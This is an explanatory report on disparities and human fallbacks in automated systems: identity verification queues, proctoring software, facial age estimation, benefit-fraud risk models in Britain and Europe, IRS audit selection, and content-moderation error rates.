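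The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis also published ID.me's own records of average waits, measured from the moment a user had uploaded everything an agent needed. They include these figures, in minutes:

| State | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North Dakota | 575 | 3 | 89 |
| Washington | 343 | 2 | 104 |
| California | 281 | 3 | 120 |
| New Jersey | 6 | 3 | 95 |
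| Mississippi | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In April 2021, the average wait for human review was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states. Three months later, it was a few minutes, so the delay caused by a false rejection depended heavily on when it happened.

The length of the queue for human review also affects how much a disparity in rejection rates delays people. If an automated check rejected a group 5.5 percentage points more often than average, the smallest excess consistent with Dingo's result for Black participants, members of that group would wait an average of 15 extra minutes each with California's April queue, but only 10 extra seconds with the July queue. (The GSA study does not name its vendors, so this estimate may combine figures from different systems.) An agency that can't quickly fix its face matcher can still reduce the extra wait by hiring more agents.

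The committees criticised ID.me for removing the option to book an appointment, which the company had decided was "hindering efficiency". An open-ended queue is hardest on people who share a phone or rely on a library computer. In 2021, about 15% of American adults had no smartphone and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Technical.ly reported ID.me's response that more than 80% of users verified themselves without an agent, typically in under ten minutes. The company attributed the long waits to the unprecedented number of claims, the effects of Covid and outdated state technology.

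New Jersey's short wait impressed the committees, who pointed out that the state had also hired a company to verify people in person. That may have shortened the wait, but the records don't establish it. Mississippi's wait was even shorter in April 2021, and New Jersey's rose to 95 minutes the following January, when waits rose in most other states too. Waits in Mississippi, South Carolina and Delaware stayed at three or four minutes that month, which suggests that staffing or the terms of each state's contract also affected them.

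None of these records shows who waited. According to Biometric Update, the committees' opening letter to ID.me raised concerns about people with darker skin and older people, but the published wait times are not broken down by race or age. They are also averages for users who reached an agent, so they exclude anyone who gave up waiting.

Abandoned identity checks are hard to interpret, even when agencies count them. In *Recommendation 2*, its advice to state unemployment agencies, the non-profit U.S. Digital Response, which helps governments with technology, explains that an agency can't distinguish a criminal who gave up from a genuine claimant who lacked a document or didn't understand the instructions. Vendors and agencies both look better if they count everyone who dropped out as a fraudster they stopped. The organisation recommends reporting unfinished checks separately from those with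 positive signs of fraud, and linking them to claim records so that agencies can compare completion rates by race. Without that comparison, agencies could miss a group that has the same rejection rate as everyone else but loses far more people in the queue.

### A courier and a dark photo

Human reviewers can also turn away genuine users. According to Uber, this happened to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, who lost access to the app, and therefore to his work, in 2021.

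The Uber Eats app asks couriers for selfies and compares them with their profile photos. *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) summarises the account of this process that Uber gave at a preliminary hearing. Couriers can choose a computer or a human check. If the computer rejects a selfie, three people review it. In a human check, the courier fails if at least two of three reviewers think the photos don't match. Manjang, the claimant, completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the computer for 36 and passed them all. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed one, in December 2020.

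Uber put a failure on his record after he did not register a substitute courier. That questionable result from a human check was already on file in late April 2021, when Uber's systems separately flagged four login attempts whose times and locations suggested that more than one person was using the account. These flags triggered his deactivation on 30 April.

Uber gave Manjang a different explanation at the time, telling him that he had shared his account and that his photos did not match. He asked for a person to compare them. His complaint should have gone to an independent review team, but it went to a support team that had no access to the photo records and did not pass it on. Uber restored the account on 16 September, nearly 20 weeks after deactivating it, but did not tell him. When it later recovered the December selfie, it concluded that the photo was dark but probably showed Manjang.

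No trial tested this account. Manjang's lawyers argued that Uber's records left out selfies that the app had rejected before a formal check began, and that he had to submit photos more often than white colleagues. Uber answered that these rejected selfies could not lead to deactivation. That may be true, but repeated requests for a new selfie still delay a courier who is trying to start work, and a log of completed checks wouldn't show them. His side also quoted Uber's statement that it was "unable to establish what review (if any) took place" after the deactivation (Employment Tribunals, *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, 2023).

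The tribunal refused to strike out the claim, and the parties settled in March 2024. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund the case. The Commission attributes the suspension to a failed recognition check and a subsequent automated process in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, and complains that Manjang had no effective way to challenge it. Uber maintained that automated face verification was not the reason for the suspension, and told BBC News, in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, that its checks include "robust human review". Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the software was biased, as Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* points out.

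The record doesn't firmly support the common account of this case as one of racist software. Nor does it show that people were worse than the computer at recognising Manjang. If his single failure had fallen at random among the 43 checks, there would have been a 16% chance of it falling on one done by a person. (A later section covers how accurately people match faces.) There is firmer evidence that the fallback failed, since Uber admitted that his complaint never reached its independent review team.

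### Exam software that loses sight of a face

Software that monitors online exams often only has to detect that a face is present, which is easier than checking identity, but it still does this less well for some students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who could not sign in to a practice bar exam because the software reported poor lighting, even in the brightest room of his apartment. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Watching the watchers* that software used for law exams flagged people with certain skin tones more readily.

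*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) measured the problem in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The software, Respondus Monitor, records each student and raises a flag when, for example, a face disappears or a second person comes into view. It then gives the student a low, medium or high priority for instructor review. The researchers sorted the study's 357 students by skin tone, using their photos.

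| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the extra flags for darker-skinned students came from the software losing track of their faces. These students were also significantly more likely to be given a medium or high priority. A few heavily flagged students can raise the average in a group of 41, but the study also found a difference using rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to extreme values.

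To see whether the students had behaved differently, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They found no significant difference between groups in apparent cheating, noise or movement out of view, though the comparison of cheating is weak because only 12 recordings showed possible signs of it. Students with medium and darker skin more often had a light behind or beside them, which could explain some of the gap, but lighting did not predict flags among students as a whole.

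The software gave eight of those 12 suspicious recordings a low priority, which is meant to indicate that the instructor may not need to look at them. An instructor who followed the scores would have missed those eight and spent time on students whose faces the software couldn't find. Similarly, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes a 2021 test in which six students cheated on request. The software flagged none of them, and a person who watched the videos caught one.

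Proctoring software can flag disabled students for behaviour their disability requires. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) collects reports of software flagging neurodivergent students for repetitive movements or for looking away from the screen. One student was removed from a test for using a zoom function, and another started late because the system had no record of their agreed adjustments. The reports give no rates. Better face detection wouldn't prevent the movement flags, because the software detects the movements correctly but wrongly treats them as suspicious.

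The Louisville study did not track what instructors did with the flags. The university knew of only three cases in which the software's output had supported a formal accusation, but instructors told the researchers that they often handled suspected cheating informally.

In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested the human review stage of the Duolingo English Test. They took recordings of test takers who had already passed a security review and attached fake alerts suggesting that the person had been typing from another source. The reviewers, called proctors, did not know the alerts were fake. They should have rejected every alert, but rejected 50%. After Duolingo told proctors to uphold an alert only if the video showed suspicious behaviour, they rejected 71% of a new set of fake alerts.

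| Fake alerts rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |

Duolingo's model wrongly flags about 1% of honest test takers. Even if that rate were the same for every nationality, proctors following the original guidelines would have upheld false alerts against about 8 in 1,000 honest Chinese test takers and 3 in 1,000 Western ones, assuming they treated real false alarms like the fake ones. The revised guidelines narrowed the gap between Chinese and Western test takers, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers stayed at about 28 percentage points. Each nationality group had only 15 to 30 people, and the two rounds used different recordings several months apart, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

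Duolingo's proctors come mostly from the Americas and Europe, which may be part of the explanation. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found signs that proctors report fewer violations by test takers of nationalities similar to their own. They found no such effect for gender or age.

### Adults who look too young

In facial age estimation, the gap between the legal limit and the challenge age allows for estimates that are several years off. The calculation below applies a Challenge-25 rule, with a legal limit of 18, to three invented groups. In the group with typical errors, estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of 3 years. In the group with larger errors, the standard deviation is 5 years. In the third group, estimates are 3 years too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years.

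| True age and result | Typical errors | Larger errors | Looks 3 years younger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17, wrongly admitted | 0.4% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 22, sent to document check | 84% | 73% | 98% |
| 26, sent to document check | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| 30, sent to document check | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| 35, sent to document check | Under 0.1% | 2% | 1% |

The buffer cuts the share of 17-year-olds in the typical group who would pass as 18 from 37% to almost none, but it also means that most 22-year-olds in every group need a document. The unfairness appears among people in their late twenties and thirties, whom the rule is supposed to let through. Compared with a 30-year-old in the typical group, one in the group with larger errors is more than three times as likely to need a document, and one in the group whose ages the software underestimates is five times as likely. An operator who tested only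 whether minors got in would conclude that the software worked best for the group whose ages it underestimates.

Published rankings tend to lead with the share of minors who pass. Biometric Update reported that in the first round of NIST's current tests, in May 2024, between 4.7% and 35.3% of minors passed a Challenge-25 check on application photos, depending on the algorithm. The best result fell to 2.4% in October 2024 and to 1.7%, from Dermalog, in May 2026. The improvement since the first round is clear, but the last two figures each have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the difference between them could be chance.

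For adults, an operator has to look further into NIST's results, to the share of people of each age whom an algorithm places below the challenge age. NIST also assesses accuracy by sex, race and region of birth, and counts the photos for which the algorithm produces no estimate. Regula, which makes one of the tested algorithms, notes that these failures often send users to a slower check too, so an operator should add them to the escalation rate.

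The document check also makes errors. Regula's algorithm delayed 126 in every 1,000 adults under Challenge-25. If those 126 then had to pass a document and selfie comparison that wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, the range for the four better products in the GSA study, 13 to 20 of them would fail. They would be old enough and hold a valid document, but would still need a third way to prove their age.

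## Benefit fraud scores and who gets investigated

Some claimants who pass an identity check lie about their income, savings or household. According to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, and all overpayments, including fraud, for 8.5%. These are shares of money, so they don't show how many claimants cheat. Checking every claim thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so agencies in several countries use software to choose whom to check. In the cases below, people in groups such as foreign nationals, older claimants, women or Black taxpayers were more likely to be chosen.

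### From old cases to a new referral

A fraud model is trained on a table of past cases. Each row contains what the agency knew about a claim, along with an outcome, such as whether a caseworker found fraud. Training finds the combinations of inputs that went with fraud, and the model then gives each new claim a score. Caseworkers can review only a limited number of claims, so the agency refers the claims with the highest scores. As with the selfie scores in an earlier section, the ratio between two groups' referral rates can grow as the agency refers a smaller share of claims.

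The outcomes in the table record what investigators found, which depends on which claims they checked. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims are fraudulent. Investigators check 10% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, choosing at random within each group, and find 50 frauds in A and 100 in B. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as genuine, fraud looks twice as common in group B. A model trained on this table will send more of group B's claims to investigators, who will find more fraud there, and the agency will train the next version on those results too. The agency can break the loop by training only on checked claims and including enough random checks.

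Some cases recorded as fraud may also not be fraud. DWP, the British benefits department, counts a referral by its model for Universal Credit advances as correct if a caseworker then denies the payment. Some people may be refused because they couldn't find the right document in time, and if that happens more often in one group, the model will learn to rate that group as riskier.

### What a review asks of the claimant

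When the advances model refers a request, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has dealt with it. The claimant may have to find and send more evidence. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) finds that this burden falls disproportionately on groups the model refers too often.

Claimants have to do more when DWP reviews an existing claim. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent requests evidence through the claimant's online account, and the claimant has two weeks to provide it. DWP may suspend the benefit of anyone who misses the deadline. The agent then interviews the claimant by telephone and refers the case to the counter-fraud team if they suspect fraud. Agents can send reminders, offer extra support or pause the review if, for example, the claimant is in hospital.

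DWP completed 924,000 of these reviews in 2024–25 and found something wrong in about 20% of them, so roughly 740,000 people with correct claims went through the process. The charities and advisers interviewed by the National Audit Office questioned whether DWP needed all the information it asked for. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review, which can show what goes wrong but are too few to estimate how often it happens.

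Longer suspensions have happened elsewhere in DWP. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for welfare advisers, describes claimants who lost their benefit for months after DWP's Risk Review Team flagged them as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 constituents had contacted her about such suspensions. That team's work is separate from the advances model, though critics sometimes treat them as the same.

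DWP has so far used simple rules and random selection to choose cases for Targeted Case Reviews, but this may change. In November 2026 it was testing a model to choose them, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP has used the advances model since May 2022. It is the best-documented British example because DWP published a fairness assessment of it in July 2025. The assessment covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone had requested several advances, DWP picked one at random so that frequent applicants would not distort the results.

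The statistical annex compares groups by *relative likelihood*, which is one group's rate divided by a comparison group's. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the figure is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The last column below is the product of the first two, and gives the relative chance that a request was both referred by the model and refused by a caseworker.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral was correct | Referred and refused |
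|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

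The figure of 49.24 is for claimants aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data, since most people that old can't claim Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner or are moving from tax credits. The figure can still be used to work out upper limits on referral rates, which DWP did not publish. No group can have a referral rate above 100%, so the rate for claimants aged 35–44 was at most 1/49.24, or about 2%, and the rate for those aged 55–65 was at most 5.7%. The model therefore referred only a small minority of requests from these two age groups.

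The results for claimants aged 55–65 are more worrying because the group is less unusual. The model referred them nearly three times as often as claimants aged 35–44, but its referrals of the older group were only 58% as likely to be correct. DWP accepts that the model works less well for older claimants than the department would expect. Age is the only protected characteristic (a trait covered by British equality law) that the model uses as an input. The model uses it because age can affect the size of an advance.

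For non-UK nationals, referrals were more than twice as common, but caseworkers refused the referred requests at practically the same rate as for UK nationals. The difference between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant. One reading is that fraudsters more often submit requests that look like those of foreign nationals, and that the model picks these out about as accurately as it picks out others. Another is that caseworkers refuse more genuine foreign claimants, for instance because their documents are harder to check, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The published figures are compatible with both. Either way, a genuine claimant from abroad was more than twice as likely to face a referral. (A later section covers what equal hit rates can and can't prove.)

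DWP classed the results for couples as a "good" outcome because couples had both fewer referrals and fewer correct ones. That test uses only the direction of the two figures, not their size. The model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, but those referrals were only 24% as likely to be correct. Couples are among the groups with the lowest share of correct referrals. Under the same test, DWP classed the nationality result as inconsistent, although those referrals were about equally accurate. DWP describes the analysis as experimental, and it would do well to change this test.

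#### Characteristics DWP did not measure

DWP could test only age out of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It asks claimants optional questions about the others but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants respond, and fewer than 70% of those the model referred as high-risk had done so. DWP added measures of nationality, couple status and reported illness to understand the model better, but it warns against using them as stand-ins for race, marriage or disability.

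The 70% rule has a sound purpose, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But under this rule, the agency won't know whether its model refers Black claimants, women or disabled people too often until response rates rise. A survey of a random sample of referred claimants could provide some of the missing data.

#### Accuracy, delay and blind referrals

According to the annex, the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample, measured by the share of requests that caseworkers confirmed as fraudulent, and this sample combined random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk, the model's hit rate could have been at most twice the sample's, so DWP presumably drew the same fraction of low-risk requests as of high-risk ones, or reweighted the results.

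The median delay for approved referrals was one day, no longer than the delay for requests that other fraud controls stopped. DWP relies heavily on this figure to conclude that concerns about unfair treatment are minimal.

The design also relies on blind referral, in which caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged and which are low-risk ones chosen at random. This makes it harder for them to assume the model is right. Blind referral is better than telling caseworkers which claimants the model flagged. But it hides only the score, so a caseworker can still see that a claimant is foreign and may judge that claimant more harshly.

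### The dispute over the model's value

The savings were small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to a committee of MPs, DWP's most senior official reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by flagging around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Schofield, 2025). DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It can't say what the model costs because it doesn't track that spending separately from its other data analysis.

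Whether 7,000 rejections justify the burden depends on how many genuine claimants the model also referred. That number would be 7,000 if one referral in two was correct, and 63,000 if only one in ten was. DWP's fairness assessment gives only relative figures, so outsiders can't work out the actual number.

DWP defends the model by saying that it works alongside other controls, and that together they have prevented much more fraud. In 2020, the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. DWP estimates that fraud then fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Fraud has probably fallen since 2020, but the last two ranges overlap too much to show whether it fell while the model was in use. Schofield also conceded that DWP has no formal programme of random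 checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, collected critics' arguments. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination and then used this as an excuse. DWP eventually published an official record of the model but withheld 17 fields, saying the details could help fraudsters. Selman pointed out that people can complain to a regulator when the same exemption is applied to a freedom of information request, but not when it is applied to these records.

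DWP's argument for secrecy has some merit, since a fraudster who knew that the model ignored requests below a certain amount would ask for slightly less. But the figures critics most need, group-level referral and hit rates, would be of little use to a fraudster.

According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the MP Ben Spencer asked in October 2026 how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That answer can be true if a caseworker's review of an advance doesn't count as an investigation, but it leaves the substance of the question unanswered.

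#### The monitoring authority's finding

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit took effect, also looked into the model after receiving reports that certain nationalities were more likely to have their payments suspended. The IMA closed the inquiry with no further action in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published on 6 August. Data that DWP showed to IMA staff, some of it classified, assured them that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA concluded that the European citizens it protects were not at increased risk of disadvantage.

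This finding deserves some weight, since the IMA saw evidence that the public hasn't seen. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer foreign nationals more often through inputs correlated with nationality, and DWP's own figures show that this one did. The IMA doesn't explain in its summary how it reconciled its conclusion with the figure of 2.27. The disparity may fall mainly on people from outside Europe, which DWP's published analysis wouldn't show because it groups all non-UK nationals together.

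#### Whether DWP retrained the model

In July 2025, DWP promised to retrain the model and then measure whether the disparities in age and nationality had shrunk. Its official record from that December lists such disparities as a reason for retraining but gives no date for any retraining. In April 2026, Trendall reported that the details would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about that assessment, is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September. The IMA's decision came between those dates and does not mention the assessment. All the relative likelihoods in the table predate the promise to retrain, so they can't show whether the model has improved.

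### Sweden, Denmark and France

Swedish journalists were able to test how often a fraud model wrongly flags people in different groups, a question DWP left open. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024), by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, examined a model that the Social Insurance Agency used to select parents for investigation when they claimed a benefit for days spent at home with a sick child. The agency refused to release details of the model, so the journalists obtained data on investigations from 2017 that an official inspectorate had already collected.

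The data covered just over 6,000 people. The model had selected about 5,000 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,000 or so at random. The journalists used the random group to estimate how common errors were among claimants in general, so they could compare the people the model flagged with the people it should have flagged. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and that it wrongly flagged members of these groups more often. It was also worse at finding men and better-off people who had claimed too much.

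Dividing a random group of 1,000 by sex, income and background leaves few errors in each subgroup, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. The data were also seven years old when the journalists published. The agency answered that a person checks every flagged application and that anyone entitled to the benefit receives it. The Swedish data protection authority opened an inquiry in 2025, and the agency stopped using the model while the inquiry was under way. The authority then closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

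Denmark has gone further than Britain in using such models. DWP told the National Audit Office that Denmark has around 100 machine learning models for tackling fraud, and cited it as an example of what is possible when government databases are used together. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) was more critical of the same databases. It described one Danish model that is used to find people who claim to live alone but may have a partner, partly from unusual living arrangements, and another that uses ties to foreign countries. The first model may flag a family with three generations in one home as unusual. Amnesty did not get the data it needed to measure error rates, so its report is better evidence of how the models could discriminate than of how much they do. It argued that the system may amount to "social scoring", which the EU's AI Act has banned since February 2025. The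 Danish benefits agency rejected that description.

In France, the family benefits agency, CNAF, has given claimants a risk score since about 2010. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions and showed in 2023 that a low income, unemployment and a disabled worker's benefit could all raise the score. The model mostly predicts overpayments, many of which are honest mistakes. People with irregular work have to report changes more often, so they have more chances to make mistakes. A model can therefore predict mistakes accurately and still cast suspicion on people who meant no harm. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty's French branch, asked France's highest administrative court to end the scoring.

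### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare allowance as fraudsters, and some were ruined. From 2013, it used a model to score applications for the risk of error, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had scored them highly. This resembles DWP's blind referral, but it didn't include random low-risk cases, which might have led the official to expect some flags to be right and others wrong.

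The consequences were severe because of how the authority applied the law. A family's childcare allowance could come to more than €10,000 a year. If a parent had missed a signature or couldn't prove they had paid their own small share of the fees, the authority could demand the whole allowance back. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. Parents who had done little or nothing wrong owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, and many marriages broke down.

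The authorities also placed children of affected parents in care, 1,115 of them between 2015 and 2020 according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely. The comparison can't rule out that debt pushed some families into crisis, but the count alone doesn't prove that the tax authority caused the placements.

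A Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

People often and rightly cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms, but the model was only one of the causes. Many of the best-known victims came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency and then stopped the allowance of every parent who used it. The tax authority demanded full repayment because of how it interpreted the law, and the highest administrative court had upheld that interpretation until 2019. A false flag in the British advances system usually leads to a day's delay and some paperwork, whereas in the Netherlands people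 could lose their homes. An agency that can't make its model more accurate can still limit the consequences for people it wrongly flags.

### What the model predicts

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study is the clearest example of how a disparity can arise without any input for race, and of how much depends on what the agency designs its model to find.

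The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They report the gap as a range because one way of using those probabilities tends to understate it and another tends to overstate it. They checked the approach against North Carolina voter records, in which voters report their own race.

Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment for workers on low wages. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers considerably more often than others. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits its claimants at a high rate, but that isn't the main explanation for the gap. The IRS usually does these audits by post. It asks for proof, for example that a child lived with the claimant, and may hold back the refund until the proof arrives.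 If the claimant doesn't reply, the IRS can disallow the credit and record the audit as a success.

Elzayn and colleagues then used random audits, which the IRS carries out for research, to simulate other ways of choosing among people who claim the credit. An invented example shows why the choice matters:

| | Simple returns | Complex returns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an error | 50% | 30% |
| Average size of an error | $2,000 | $10,000 |
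| Expected recovery per audit | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Share filed by Black taxpayers | 30% | 10% |

If the IRS uses a model that ranks returns by the chance of an error, it audits simple returns. Half of these audits find an error, and 30% fall on Black taxpayers. If the model instead ranks returns by the expected amount of the error, the IRS audits complex returns. Only 30% of those audits find an error, but they recover three times as much money, and 10% fall on Black taxpayers. Neither model uses race, and both can be perfectly accurate at what they predict.

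The simulations with real returns showed a similar pattern. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants at higher rates than others. Three choices tended to raise their audit rate: minimising the share of audits that find nothing, looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, and limiting the number of complex returns. None of these is obviously unreasonable, since an audit that finds nothing wastes a taxpayer's time, and auditing a return with business income takes a trained examiner much longer than checking a child's address by letter. But the IRS could have made other choices. In 2023, its commissioner acknowledged that the agency's early research supported the finding of a disparity, and the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits of the credit.

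DWP's Targeted Case Reviews had a 20% hit rate in 2024–25, lower than the 24% it found in a random sample of claims for its annual fraud statistics. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two are hard to compare because the reviews look for larger errors, while the random sample counts anything from 10p upwards. That is a fair explanation, but DWP's equality analysis justifies the over-representation of certain protected groups by saying that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. DWP can't discount an unfavourable hit rate and still rely on that gain without explaining how it measured both.

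A model could also be trained to find claimants who are underpaid. The National Audit Office reports that British claimants received £3.7 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, and a further £1.2 billion less because of official errors. Such a model would still send some groups to a caseworker more often than others, but a correct referral would raise the claimant's payment.

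## Content moderation appeals and who reaches a person

A fraud model picks out claims for a caseworker to check before the agency decides them. On social media platforms, software often removes a post or suspends an account first, and a person reviews the case only if the user appeals. A group can therefore be worse off because too few of its cases reach a person.

### From a wrongful removal to a reinstated post

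Four rates determine how many of a group's legitimate posts stay down by mistake. The first is the share of legitimate posts that the platform wrongly removes (*r*). The others are the share of those removals that users appeal (*a*), the share of appeals that a person reviews (*h*), and the share of reviewed posts that the platform reinstates (*s*). If a post can come back only after human review, the share of legitimate posts that stays down is

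r × (1 − a × h × s)

Suppose two groups each publish 100,000 posts, all of them within the rules:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Appealed | 200 (20%) | 200 (10%) |
| Reviewed by a person | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Reinstated | 120 (75%) | 60 (50%) |
| Still down | 880 | 1,940 |

The platform wrongly removes twice as many of group B's posts, yet each group files 200 appeals, and reviewers see fewer posts from group B. Counting only appeals would show no disparity.

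A wrongly removed post has a 12% chance of being reinstated in group A and a 3% chance in group B. Group B's members rarely appeal, so a better appeals process can't do much for them, and most of the final gap comes from the removals themselves. If group B had group A's appeal, review and reinstatement rates, 1,760 of its wrongly removed posts would still stay down. If the platform instead halved its wrongful removals of group B's posts and changed nothing else, 970 would stay down.

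A platform can't fill in this table from its appeals records, because a wrongful removal that nobody appeals looks just like a correct one. It would have to check a random sample of removals, as with missed frauds.

### Mistakes by commercial moderation services

Researchers have mostly studied the first rate, because they can send posts to moderation software and see what it flags. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that websites can use to screen posts. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of posts that people had already labelled as hateful or not. Half the posts in each collection were hateful.

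The table shows the results for two of the collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with explicit hate speech. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements that express hatred implicitly, with few slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
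| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

A website that automatically removed whatever Google's service flagged would have deleted more than half of the harmless comments in the first collection. If it had used Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, it would have deleted very few harmless posts but left up three-quarters of the veiled hate in the second collection. Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective scored hateful ToxiGen posts higher than harmless ones 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful posts.

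The errors were worse for posts about certain groups. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

To test whether merely mentioning a group raised the score, Hartmann and colleagues replaced neutral words for a minority with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly.

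A shift of that size can determine whether a moderator reviews the post. Some websites send only posts with middling scores to a moderator and automatically remove those with high scores. If the middle band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a post scoring 0.45 goes to a moderator, but an additional 0.24 raises its score to 0.69, and the site removes it without review.

The services also flagged people who were answering hate speech. When Hartmann and colleagues read 928 of the wrongly flagged posts, they classed 6% to 9% of each service's errors as counter-speech. They also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed errors and 2% to 10% of the other services' to be hateful after all.

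These results show that a post *about* a minority is more likely to cause a false alarm. The collections don't identify the writers, so we can't tell from them how often the software removes posts *by* members of that minority. Members of a group probably mention it more often than other people do, but they also post about other subjects. The audit covered services for sale in 2024, not the systems that Facebook or TikTok run themselves.

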